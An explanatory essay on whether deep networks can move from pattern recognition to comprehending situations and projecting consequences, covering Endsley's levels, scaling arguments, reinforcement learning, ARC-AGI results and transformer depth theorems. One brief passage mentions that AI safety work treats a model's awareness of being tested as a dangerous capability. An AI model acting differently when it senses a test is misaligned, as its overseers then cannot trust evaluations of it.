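# Can deep learning go from recognising patterns to understanding situations and reasoning about consequences?

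## What lies between recognising things and knowing what to do

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, programs made of many layers of simple numerical units, to fit large collections of examples. Programmers do not write down the rules of the task. Since about 2012 this has been the leading way to make computers recognise things such as the object in a photograph or the words in a recording, and later to predict the likely next word of a text. This ability is usually called pattern recognition. The network maps an input to a label or a likely continuation, based on the many examples it trained on.

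Acting sensibly takes more than recognising things. A driver who can name everything in the street still has to work out what matters, what is about to happen, and what braking or steering would change. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether deep learning can supply these further steps and what that would require.

### Perception, comprehension, projection

The standard account of those steps comes from aviation. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots and their aircraft, defined situation awareness (also called "situational awareness") in 1988 and built the definition into a larger model of how people decide in 1995. The National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes the 1988 definition and marks its three levels. At level 1, a person perceives the "elements in the environment" within a certain region and span of time. Level 2 is "the comprehension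 of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), an article for people who test military equipment, uses an air traffic controller to show how the levels build on one another. The controller perceives which aircraft are in the airspace and where they are. She comprehends where each one is heading and what the weather implies for it, and she projects whether two courses will cross. Then she decides and gives an instruction, an aircraft changes position, and she has to perceive the airspace again. In Endsley's 1995 model, decision and action come after situation awareness and lead back to perception.

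At level 2, "meaning" depends on someone's goals. The controller needs only the facts about the airspace that bear on keeping aircraft apart. The levels can also fail separately. In one experiment the article describes, an operator monitoring a fully automated system had poorer comprehension than under partial automation or none. Good awareness makes a good decision more likely, but a person may understand a situation perfectly well and still choose badly.

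Pattern recognition is valuable in this scheme. Experienced controllers pick out the relevant aircraft almost automatically, and they reach level 3 sooner than novices do. The same habit sometimes leads them to overlook an aircraft whose type does not match the one on their flight strip, the slip that records each flight's details. This raises the question of how far recognition in machines can do the work of the higher levels, and where it starts to mislead.

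In AI safety, "situational awareness" can also mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. Grey and Segerie (2025) list this among dangerous capabilities in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. The discussion below uses Endsley's sense, as do Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *AI Awareness*, who classify a system's knowledge of its own identity and limits as "self-awareness".

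### The levels as computations

Endsley wrote about people and did not express any of this in probabilities. Anyone who wants a machine to do the same work more or less has to use them, and Endsley's ideas translate into probabilities fairly directly.

Perception becomes P(label | input), the probability of each possible label given what the sensors deliver. A program that computes this is a classifier.

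In probabilistic terms, comprehension is an estimate of the hidden state, written P(state | everything observed so far). The state is the set of facts that determine what can happen next, and it is hidden because the sensors show only part of it. When a network holds its current estimate as a list of numbers, researchers call that list a latent state. This estimate leaves out part of comprehension, because a probability over facts does not record why the facts matter. Goals have to enter separately, through the choice of which facts belong in the state and the values the machine attaches to outcomes.

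Projection can be written as P(next state | state, do(action)), where "do" marks an action that somebody imposes on the system from outside, as distinct from an event that an observer merely sees happen. An internal model that makes this prediction is a world model. Endsley's wording mentions only the future status of the elements, which may be enough for someone watching a radar screen, but a machine that acts must also predict the effects of actions. The survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) ranks actions, whether the agent's own or another's, as the most important source of the changes an agent must foresee.

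The machine then plans by comparing the predicted results of several possible actions before choosing one. It weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest average. In symbols, it picks the action a that maximises the sum of P(s′ | s, do(a)) × U(s′) over all possible next states s′, where U(s′) measures how good the outcome s′ would be.

### A ball in the road

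A car travels at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. A ball rolls out from between two parked cars, 25 m ahead. Full braking takes 7 m/s off the car's speed every second, and some delay t passes before the brakes bite. The stopping distance is then

v·t + v²/(2a) = 14t + 14²/(2 × 7) = 14t + 14 metres.

Braking always takes 14 m, so the car stops before the ball's path only if the delay before braking is shorter than about 0.8 s. In the last row of the table, a child runs out one second after the ball, and the system reacts only to the child.

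| What happens | Delay after the ball appears | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching the 25 m mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to the ball quickly | 0.5 s | 21 m | has already stopped |
| Reacts to the ball slowly | 1 s | 28 m | 6.5 m/s |
| Waits for the child, then reacts quickly | 1.5 s | 35 m | 11.8 m/s |

A ball rolling into the road is a reason to brake hard because a child may run after it, since the ball itself would do a car little harm. A system that only recognises the ball has not predicted the child. Even if it recognises children with perfect accuracy, it could still be too late, because it cannot recognise the child until the child is in view.

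Understanding a situation involves working out things that no single image shows. Two successive frames give the ball's speed and direction, and the gap between the parked cars shows where it came from. Somebody may be running after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child is playing behind the parked cars in 100 of every 10,000 such moments, and that a ball rolls out in 20 of those 100. Among the 9,900 moments with no child, a ball still rolls out in about 20, because of the wind or a slope. So when a ball appears, the system's estimate of the chance that an unseen child is behind the cars rises from one in a hundred to about one half.

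Projection starts from that estimate and predicts the result of each possible action. At a steady speed the car reaches the ball's path in 1.8 s, about when a child one second behind the ball would. If it brakes within half a second, it stops 4 m short. Planning then compares the two outcomes. Braking is clearly better if a child is as likely to follow as not. Even if the chance is only one in fifty, braking is still better as long as hitting a child counts as more than fifty times as bad as a needless stop.

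Engineers could also skip these steps by training a network on many recordings of careful drivers until it maps the image of a rolling ball straight to "brake". Much of the disagreement among researchers is about this short cut. On this street the network would behave just as well as a system that goes through every step, but the two might behave differently out of distribution, that is, in conditions unlike those in the training data. On ice, for example, the brakes may slow the car at only 2 m/s², and the braking distance alone grows to 49 m. If its predictions about ice are right, a system that predicts the results of its actions can find that braking will fail and that steering might not, while a system that has learned only to brake for balls will still brake.

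### How the networks compute

The simplest design is the feedforward network, which computes its output in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer below and passes it through a simple function, most often max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015). In a network for images, the first layer typically responds to edges, the next to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects and whole objects. The final layer gives a score for every category. For a photograph of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf, the example network in their review gave 16 to "Samoyed", 5.7 to "Papillon" and 0.4 to "white wolf". The network keeps nothing from this computation when it processes the next picture.

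A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a state, which it updates at each step from the new input and the old state: s(t) = f(U·x(t) + W·s(t−1)). Here x(t) is the input at step t, and U and W are tables of weights that stay the same at every step. The state s is a compressed record of everything so far, so it is a natural place to keep an estimate of something the input doesn't show directly, such as the ball's speed. LeCun and colleagues point out that, unrolled over time, such a network is equivalent to a very deep feedforward network whose layers all share one set of weights. This depth makes it hard to train, because the correction signals sent back through the steps during training tend to shrink to nothing or grow out of control. "Looped" and "recursive" networks are recent forms of the same idea.

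Current language models use a third design, the transformer, in which each position in the input can draw on every other through a mechanism called attention. As Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021) describe it in *Deep Learning for AI*, each position computes a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. The network compares one position's query with the keys of the others, scales the matches so that they add up to 1, and uses them as weights in an average of the values. In "the dog dropped the ball because it was wet", the position of "it" can therefore take in more from "ball" than from "dog". A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so for any single word it works much like a feedforward network. But a language model adds each word it produces to its own input and runs again. If it writes out intermediate steps before it answers, a practice known as written reasoning or chain of thought,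 it runs many times for one question.

Networks learn their weights in two main ways. In training by prediction, the procedure compares the network's output with the right answer, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The right answer may be a label that a person attached, or a piece of the data that the procedure hid, such as a missing word, in which case nobody has to label anything. In training by reward, or reinforcement learning, the network tries things, each result receives a numerical score, and the procedure strengthens the behaviour that scored highly.

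Bengio and colleagues note that learning by reward gets little information from each trial. A label from among N categories conveys at most log₂ N bits, about ten for a thousand categories, and a reward conveys only a few, whereas text and video are full of structure that a network can learn to predict. The advantage of learning by reward is that the network learns from the results of its own choices, while a network that predicts recordings learns what usually follows what. However, the reward indicates only how good a result was, not what changed in the world.

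### Why the question arose after 2012

Until about 2010 the problem was at level 1. Computers were poor at telling what was in a picture, and there was little point in asking a network what a scene implied when it could not reliably find the objects. Speech recognition improved first. Bengio and colleagues recall that in 2009 two graduate students slightly beat the best existing system on a standard test, and that by 2012 a similar network was improving voice search on Android phones. Also in 2012, a deep network entered the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand classes of object, and almost halved the error rate. Computer vision researchers soon replaced their hand-built methods with deep networks.

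Once recognition worked reasonably well, the steps after it became the obvious gap. At the end of their 2015 review, LeCun and colleagues said they expected major progress to come from systems that combine learned representations with complex reasoning. They already had a small example of a network that kept track of a situation. It read a 15-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings* and correctly answered where Frodo was now. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argued that solving pattern recognition problems was not enough, and that machines needed causal models of the world that could support explanation.

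*Deep Learning for Situational Understanding*, by Chakraborty, Preece and colleagues, sets a requirement for each of Endsley's levels in a network that military allies would share. For perception, the network must identify events at several scales of time and space, and for projection, it must generate future states. For comprehension, people must be able to interpret how the network works. Interpretability is useful, but it is not what Endsley meant by comprehension, because people could understand how a network works even if it had no grasp of what a situation means for their goals.

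Assessments in the early 2020s were mostly cautious. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2021 that deep learning did best at perception and was only beginning to be used for tasks that need a deliberate sequence of steps. The National Academies observed in 2022 that AI based on machine learning generally performed only simple parts of tasks, such as sorting images into categories, and held that it would need causal models to project future events. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley argued that systems built on pattern recognition lack the causal model needed to predict events, simulate possible actions or carry knowledge over to new situations. She did not test any system's ability to project, and relied on an argument by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie. All three assessments predate 2024, when developers began to train language models specifically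 for long written reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how to close the gap, and their views fall roughly into five groups. The most confident think ordinary networks will do it with more data, computing power and training, because predicting well enough requires understanding the situation. Others blame the single pass through a fixed number of layers, and want networks that apply the same weights repeatedly until the answer stops changing. Researchers who build world models think a machine has to learn the effects of actions, including its own, and that it learns these poorly from text and recordings alone. Lake and colleagues, along with many others influenced by cognitive science or symbolic AI, want learning to start from built-in notions of objects, causes and rules. Some critics doubt that neural networks of any design can get from patterns to understanding, because they believe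 understanding requires something that no amount of training can supply.

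## The view that ordinary networks get there with more training

Many of the people who built today's language models thought the network needed nothing new. They expected that as a transformer got better at predicting text, it would come to track the situations the text describes, because past a certain point it could not improve its predictions any other way.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made this case in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. To predict, a network has to compress the statistics of a huge body of text, and Sutskever thought this required learning what in the world produces them. Since people wrote the text, he reasoned, the network must learn that people have thoughts and feelings and do things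 in certain ways.

Patel objected that a system that learns to predict people can only copy them. Sutskever answered that a good enough network could extrapolate. Because it has learned from ordinary people how traits lead to behaviour, it might guess fairly well what a person of exceptional insight would do, even if no such person has ever lived. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". He also thought general intelligence would probably come from combining next-word prediction with older ideas.

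Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, has argued from how people use language. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interviewer said that he wrote deliberately, from the top down. Hinton asked him to think of the middle of a sentence, where the next word comes to mind because it fits. If people write like that, producing one word after another doesn't show a lack of understanding. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding* quotes him as saying, "You can't answer a question unless you understand the question." That claim is too broad, because a table of stored answers can answer every question in the table without understanding any of them. It is more convincing for questions that nobody has asked before.

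Hinton traces the idea to a tiny network he built in 1985. According to a summary of his Hobart lecture on the website Stellar Moments, the network learned features for each word by being trained to predict the next word in sentences about two family trees. Some of its units came to encode a person's generation or branch of the family, though the input did not label either.

### The argument in steps

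1. What comes next in a text often depends on facts that the text has not stated. In video, the next frame depends on things like the speed of a ball that has just rolled behind a car.
2. A network that keeps track of those facts predicts such moments better than one that does not.
3. Training keeps reducing the prediction error as the network, the data and the computing power grow.
4. Cheaper tricks eventually run out, and from then on the error can fall further only if the network tracks the facts.
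5. A network that tracks the facts can also predict what follows from an action, since text and video are full of actions and their results.

Training usually measures error as surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability the network gave to the word that actually came. Averaged over a large body of text, this comes to

average error = H + D.

H is the part that no predictor can remove, because the text could have continued in several ways. D measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones on average, with each context weighted by how often it occurs. If D is zero, the network gives the right probabilities in every context that the text contains. So wherever a hidden fact changes what is likely to come next, the network must be computing something that depends on that fact. The argument is close to a proof for a perfect predictor.

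The argument is weakest on the point that real networks never reach the lowest possible loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two words in every thousand depend on where some object is, and that it could be in any of four places. A network that guesses has a loss of log₂ 4 = 2 bits on each of those two words, while a network that keeps track of the object has none. If both networks have a loss of 2 bits on each of the other 998 words, the totals are 2,000 bits and 1,996 bits. The guessing network's loss is only about 0.2% higher, even though it is wrong about the object three times out of four.

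Defenders can reply that training continues, and that a gain of 0.2% is still worth having once the larger gains are gone. But a network of limited size will learn what brings the larger gains first, and its average error doesn't show which facts it has learned. Researchers have to look inside it with probing experiments, or test it on cases where guessing fails. The average is also weighted by frequency, so rare contexts hardly count. A network could be very bad at predicting what happens when a car brakes on ice, with almost no effect on its average error, if few people write about it.

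Researchers who build world models raise a separate objection to the step from tracking facts to predicting the results of actions. They argue that text records what people say rather than what happens.

### Writing the steps out

In 2023 language models were poor at problems that take several steps. When Patel raised this, Sutskever replied that they were bad at such problems only when they could not "think out loud", and that better models and special training would improve their performance considerably. Developers later built better models and gave them such training.

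In a small planning problem, a courier leaves her depot at 9:00 to collect a cake and some medicine, visiting each shop once. The bakery is 10 minutes away, but the cake will not be ready until 9:30. The pharmacy is 25 minutes away and closes at 9:45. The shops are 20 minutes apart. Which should she visit first, and when will she have both items?

A model that answers immediately has to produce "bakery" or "pharmacy" almost as its first word, so it must do all the additions and comparisons in a single pass through the network. It is likely to answer "bakery", which is wrong, because "go to the nearest one first" is common advice.

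A model that reasons in writing might begin with "If she goes to the bakery first, she arrives at 9:10 and waits until 9:30." Because the model's own words become part of its input, it can look up "9:30" at every later step. The next step only has to add 20 minutes to get 9:50, and the one after that only has to compare 9:50 with 9:45. The pharmacy is closed, so the plan fails. The model then tries the other order. The courier reaches the pharmacy at 9:25 and the bakery at 9:45, when the cake is ready.

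This is planning, and the same network does it with a longer computation. A network with 100 layers that writes 200 tokens before answering can carry a result through as many as 20,000 layers in a row. Researchers who favour repeated computation rely on theorems about computational depth, which define the limit of a single pass precisely.

Longer chains of reasoning also leave more room for mistakes. If each step is right 99% of the time, a chain of 100 steps is free of error only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). It therefore helps a great deal if a model catches its own mistakes, as recent ones sometimes do. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a passage that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote while working on a puzzle. After finding that its solution broke one of the puzzle's conditions, the model wrote, "I need to re-examine the box configuration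 and explore alternative arrangements". Longer reasoning can also be wasteful. On one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

### Rewarding the result

A model that has only learned to predict text will often reason badly in writing, because people leave out most of their steps when they write. Reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes rewards good solutions rather than accurate text prediction. Sutskever described the usual procedure in a second interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025). The model may take thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps to produce a solution to a problem. A grader scores the solution, and training applies that score to every step that led to it.

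Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the courier's problem. They differ because the program picks each word partly at random, according to the model's probabilities. Two attempts end with "pharmacy first, 9:45" and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, each successful attempt gets a credit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failed one gets −0.25. The procedure then changes the network's weights by an amount proportional to

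the sum, over all words in all attempts, of credit × gradient of log P(word | everything before it).

The gradient is the direction of change that makes the word more probable. Training therefore makes words in the two successful attempts more likely in similar circumstances and words in the other six less likely. Attempts in which the network works out the wait reach the right answer more often, so over many problems it becomes more likely to work it out, even though nobody has written a rule about waiting times.

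This partly fixes the weak point in the prediction argument. In the invented text, knowing the object's location saved 4 bits out of 2,000. In the courier's problem, the whole score depends on getting the closing time and the wait right. Good style earns nothing, and the natural-sounding answer "start with the nearest" now counts against the model.

Applying one score to every step is crude, though, because if the model makes a mistake and then corrects it, the mistake gets credit too. A model that picks a shop at random will be right half the time, which is one reason to make the grader check the finishing time as well. Sutskever pointed out that on a long task the model learns nothing until it has proposed a solution. He favours adding a value function, a running estimate of how well the attempt is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a courier's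 plan is in trouble as soon as "9:50" appears. Patel mentioned that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had thought such estimates might be hard to learn for written reasoning. Sutskever expected them to work and to make training more efficient, but not to make anything new possible.

The method also needs a way to grade answers. In Sutskever's 2023 explanation of reinforcement learning, people's judgements trained a reward function, which then trained the model. Mathematics and programming allow stricter checks, because a program can compare an answer with the known one or run the code. The courier's problem is easy to check partly because every relevant fact has already been selected and stated. On a real street, somebody would first have to notice facts such as the parked cars.

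### The record on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, provides a fairly long record of what these two additions achieved. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule, and none needs knowledge beyond basic notions such as objects and counting. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in early 2025, Chollet and colleagues kept only puzzles that at least two untrained people had solved.

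Language models that answered immediately did badly on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, solved about 5% of it. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs the test, announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length in writing, had solved 75.7%. With 172 times as much computation, it solved 87.5%. OpenAI had included public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in that model's training. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), by Chollet's group, then introduced a new version of the test, on which scores fell almost to zero. o3 scored 3%.

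By December 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025), the main results on ARC-AGI-2 were these:

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 competition, which trains further on each puzzle's examples | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with long written reasoning | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro inside a refinement program by the company Poetiq | 54% | about $30 |

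A refinement program asks the model for a solution, checks it and has the model revise it. ARC puzzles suit this well, because a proposed rule either reproduces all the example pairs or does not. Refinement raised the score from 31% to 54%, at nearly 40 times the cost per puzzle. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

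In about 18 months, scores rose from 3% to 95.8% on puzzles whose rules were supposedly new to the models. That is about as good a record as people who expect more training to be enough could have hoped for. However, AI companies publish little about their newest designs, so outsiders can't be sure that each of these systems is an ordinary transformer.

Familiarity with the test is a larger worry. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize found the model writing that the number 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. Both are correct for ARC, but the prompt contained only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training had included a good deal of ARC material, but could not tell how much this helped or whether it was deliberate. Even though the test puzzles are hidden, they are not unfamiliar to a model that has practised on thousands of similar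 ones. The 2026 score could reflect better reasoning, more practice or both.

Chollet and colleagues think the 2025 results show that current models can reliably take over a kind of task, with no new science, if their training data covers the subject and something can check the results. They expect models to be less reliable on other tasks, because a model's reasoning is tied to its knowledge in a way that, they say, human reasoning is not. They may overstate this difference, since people also reason better about familiar things. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 also consist of static picture puzzles, in which the solver's actions have no consequences. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to remove this limit.

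### Sutskever's doubt and the replies

By late 2025 Sutskever, who was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, no longer thought that more of the same training would be enough. He told Patel that from about 2020 companies could rely on more data, more computing power and a larger network to produce a better model. Patel compared this to a law of physics, because the error followed a power law, falling by the same proportion with each doubling of scale. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever did not believe that 100 times the scale would transform everything.

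Sutskever's main worry was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In his example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first. He found this hard to reconcile with the same models' excellent test scores. One explanation he offered was that companies, without quite meaning to, design their reinforcement learning tasks to resemble the tests. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well, and Patel agreed that this student would have the better career.

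He also pointed to how little practice people need, such as the roughly ten hours it takes a teenager to learn to drive. Evolution may explain some of this, since our ancestors needed good eyes and quick movements for millions of years. But it can hardly explain why people learn mathematics and programming so reliably, because neither existed until recently. Sutskever concluded that people may have a better way of learning. He said he had ideas about what it was but could not discuss them.

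None of this is a measurement, and Sutskever's company exists to pursue a different approach, so he has a reason to find fault with the current one. His complaint is about how networks learn, and he did not suggest that neural networks are the wrong kind of machine. When Patel brought up the difficulty of learning value functions, Sutskever called this a "lack of faith in deep learning".

Two days after press coverage of the interview, he qualified his remarks on X. He wrote that scaling would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to an update to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). In July 2026, when NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment that would increase his company's computing power about tenfold, he said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," but did not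 describe the research. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company might have a model that updates its own weights as it reads, but this was speculation by outsiders, and Sutskever did not comment.

People who expect more training to be enough have an answer to each part of this argument. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* addressed the supply of text by replying to Sutskever's earlier remark that the gains from scaling up pre-training (the initial training on text) had levelled off. It mainly argued that pre-training is only one part of how developers build a model. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose the following year, which fits that reply but also fits what Sutskever wrote on X.

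Patel suggested to Sutskever that if skill at programming contests does not generalise to good judgement about software, developers could add training tasks that reward that judgement. Pre-training offers some support for this, since nobody had to choose which skills to teach and, by Sutskever's own account, more pre-training made models better at more or less everything. A wide enough range of graded tasks might improve planning in the same way.

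But each of those tasks needs a grader, and Chollet and colleagues note that building graders and collecting the knowledge behind them is expensive, specialised work. People will also tend to build graders for situations they have thought of. A network trained on a million graded streets, none of them icy, may still brake for the ball when the street is icy.

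## The view that networks must repeat their computation

Some researchers think the main obstacle is the network's structure rather than its training. A network with a fixed number of layers carries out a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the question is, but following a chain of consequences can take any number of steps.

Suppose a train reaches a junction 12 minutes late. The signaller gives its platform to another train, which then has to leave by a different track. That decides which train must wait at the next junction, and so on through the evening. To find out whether the last train to the coast will run, a person has to work out each effect before the next. A transformer layer can process every line of the timetable at once, but it cannot use a result that it is still computing. So a network with ten layers can follow roughly ten effects in such a chain, unless there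 is a shortcut.

Sometimes a shortcut exists. If every station merely absorbed a few minutes of the 12-minute delay, the network could add up the slack in the timetable and subtract the total from 12 in very few steps. The argument from depth applies to chains in which each link depends irregularly on the one before.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Their task is a chain of L lookup tables, in which the entry found in one table decides where to look in the next. The last table comes first in the prompt, and the starting point comes near the end. In the transformers behind language models, each position draws only on earlier positions, so the positions that hold the tables cannot see which entry the question needs. Chen and colleagues proved that a transformer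 with L layers fails at this task whenever

H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads (separate attention computations within a layer), d the size of each, p the number of bits of precision and n the length of the prompt. A transformer with L + 1 layers can do the task at a very small size. So can a transformer with one layer, if it may write out L intermediate steps.

The proof needs no unproved assumption, which is rare in this field, but it hardly constrains networks of realistic size. For one layer and a prompt of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 2.4, and it shrinks towards 1 with each additional layer. For a small research model with 24 heads of 64 numbers each, at 16 bits, the left-hand side is 24,576. The theorem describes what happens as prompts grow without limit. It also depends on the transformer reading in one direction, because a transformer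 whose positions can look both ways needs only about log L layers.

Most other results compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these results. The important class of problems is TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of "and", "or", "not" and majority gates can solve within two limits. As the input's length n grows, the number of gates must grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, and the longest path through the circuit must not grow. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and circuits need such gates to compute the averages in attention.

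A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than log n bits. The proof replaces each layer with a constant-depth circuit, and a fixed number of these circuits stacked together still has constant depth.

How much this limit rules out depends on a conjecture. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than PTIME, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, but the question was still open in August 2026. If the two classes are equal, the limit excludes nothing in PTIME. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) relies on a related assumption, that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, the class of problems that small circuits can solve when their depth grows with log n. Under that assumption, it proves that no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can directly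 evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. *Let Me Think!* (2025) makes a similar case about deciding whether two points in a network of links are connected.

Written reasoning removes the limit by giving a transformer memory as well as extra steps. A transformer that can write a number of steps polynomial in the input's length can solve exactly the problems in PTIME, at least in an idealised version where each attention head attends only to the best-matching positions. The proof has the transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a head that moves along a tape reading and writing symbols. The transformer writes down every step. To find the symbol now under the tape head, it adds up the earlier moves to get the head's position, looks for the last time the head was there, and reads what it wrote then.

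A very short chain does not help. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer that writes only about log n steps for an input of length n stays within TC⁰, because a circuit can try all possible chains at once. For example, if the input has 1,024 characters and the chain uses two symbols, a chain of ten symbols has only 1,024 possible versions.

The other option is to loop the network's layers. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied a transformer that applies the same block of layers repeatedly and receives blank tokens as working space. With about (log n)^d repetitions for an input of length n, and a polynomial number of blanks, it solves exactly the problems in TC^d, whose circuits have a depth of about (log n)^d.

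The railway example shows why so few repetitions can be enough. In the first round, the network finds which pairs of stations are one link apart. In the next, it joins these pairs to find stations up to two links apart, then four, then eight. Eleven rounds cover 1,024 links, though the network needs the blanks to record every pair. Written reasoning that followed one link at a time might need a thousand steps. But this method works only on problems that can be split into parts and solved in parallel. Most researchers believe that some problems in PTIME cannot be split this way. If they are right, (log n)^d repetitions will not solve those problems for any fixed d.

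Merrill and Sabharwal also used the idealised attention and let the precision grow with log n. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that with constant precision, the looped transformer's expressive power drops to that of AC^d, the same kind of circuit without majority gates.

These theorems show what some choice of weights can compute, but training may never find those weights. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites a result by Kraus and colleagues about this gap in written reasoning. Under their model of what transformers learn, a network can learn written steps that keep working on longer inputs only if the problem is already in TC⁰. If that model is right, training on short chains will not give a network all the computing power that written reasoning has in theory.

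### Earlier networks with memory and loops

Recurrent networks have repeated their computation since the 1980s, but the correction signals in training tended to fade over many steps. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber's long short-term memory, or LSTM (1997), gave the network a memory cell that it changes only when it needs to. In the form now usual, the cell's update is

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t),

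where g(t) is the new content and the gates f(t) and i(t) are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, the cell keeps its content, and the correction signal passes back almost unchanged. An LSTM still takes one step per element of input, however, so a short question gets few steps even if it is hard.

In 2014 Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka at DeepMind attached a separate table of memory to a network and called the result a Neural Turing Machine. The network reads from the table by taking a weighted average of its rows, so ordinary training can adjust where it reads and writes. It learned simple procedures such as copying and sorting. Its successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer (2016), also tracked the order of its writes and which rows were free. After training on random networks of links, it could answer questions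 about routes on the London Underground.

The Universal Transformer, by Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues (2018), moved the loop from the sequence to the layers. As Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Universal Reasoning Model*, it applies one block to all positions over and over:

H ← LayerNorm(H + Attention(H)), then H ← LayerNorm(H + Transition(H)).

H holds a list of numbers for each position, LayerNorm rescales them, and Transition is a small network that works on each position. The weights are the same in every round. The number of rounds can also vary between positions. In each round a position computes a probability of halting, and it stops once these probabilities add up to nearly 1. For example, a position that computes 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 stops after the third round, and its final state is a mixture of its states from the three rounds.

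### Small networks that keep improving an answer

Interest in loops grew sharply in 2025, when Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million weights and learns one kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. One network updates a fast state. After every two of those updates, another network updates a slow state, and the model reads its answer from the slow state. Wang and colleagues justified the two speeds partly by analogy with the brain. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), HRM solved 40.3% of ARC-AGI-1.

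Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the analogy and simplified the design. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single network f with two layers and 5 to 7 million weights on most tasks. It keeps three tables of numbers: the question x, the current answer y and a latent state z for working. One cycle consists of

z ← f(x + y + z), six times,

y ← f(y + z), once.

The same network updates both z and y, and the two tasks are distinguished by whether the input includes x, which it does only when the network is updating z. On a Sudoku, each table has 81 rows, one for each cell, and 512 columns. When Jolicoeur-Martineau decoded y into digits, the result was a filled-in grid, while z did not correspond to any solution. In the next cycle the network updates z again using the latest grid, so it has a chance to correct its mistakes.

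The depth works out as follows. A cycle calls the network 6 + 1 = 7 times, and each call has 2 layers, which makes 14. TRM runs three cycles in each improvement step, so a step has 42 layers, the figure that Jolicoeur-Martineau gives. With up to 16 improvement steps, the total is

2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layer applications.

Jolicoeur-Martineau uses the same formula to calculate HRM's effective depth, 4 × 3 × 2 × 16 = 384. A network with only two stored layers can therefore run more layers in sequence than an ordinary transformer does in a single pass.

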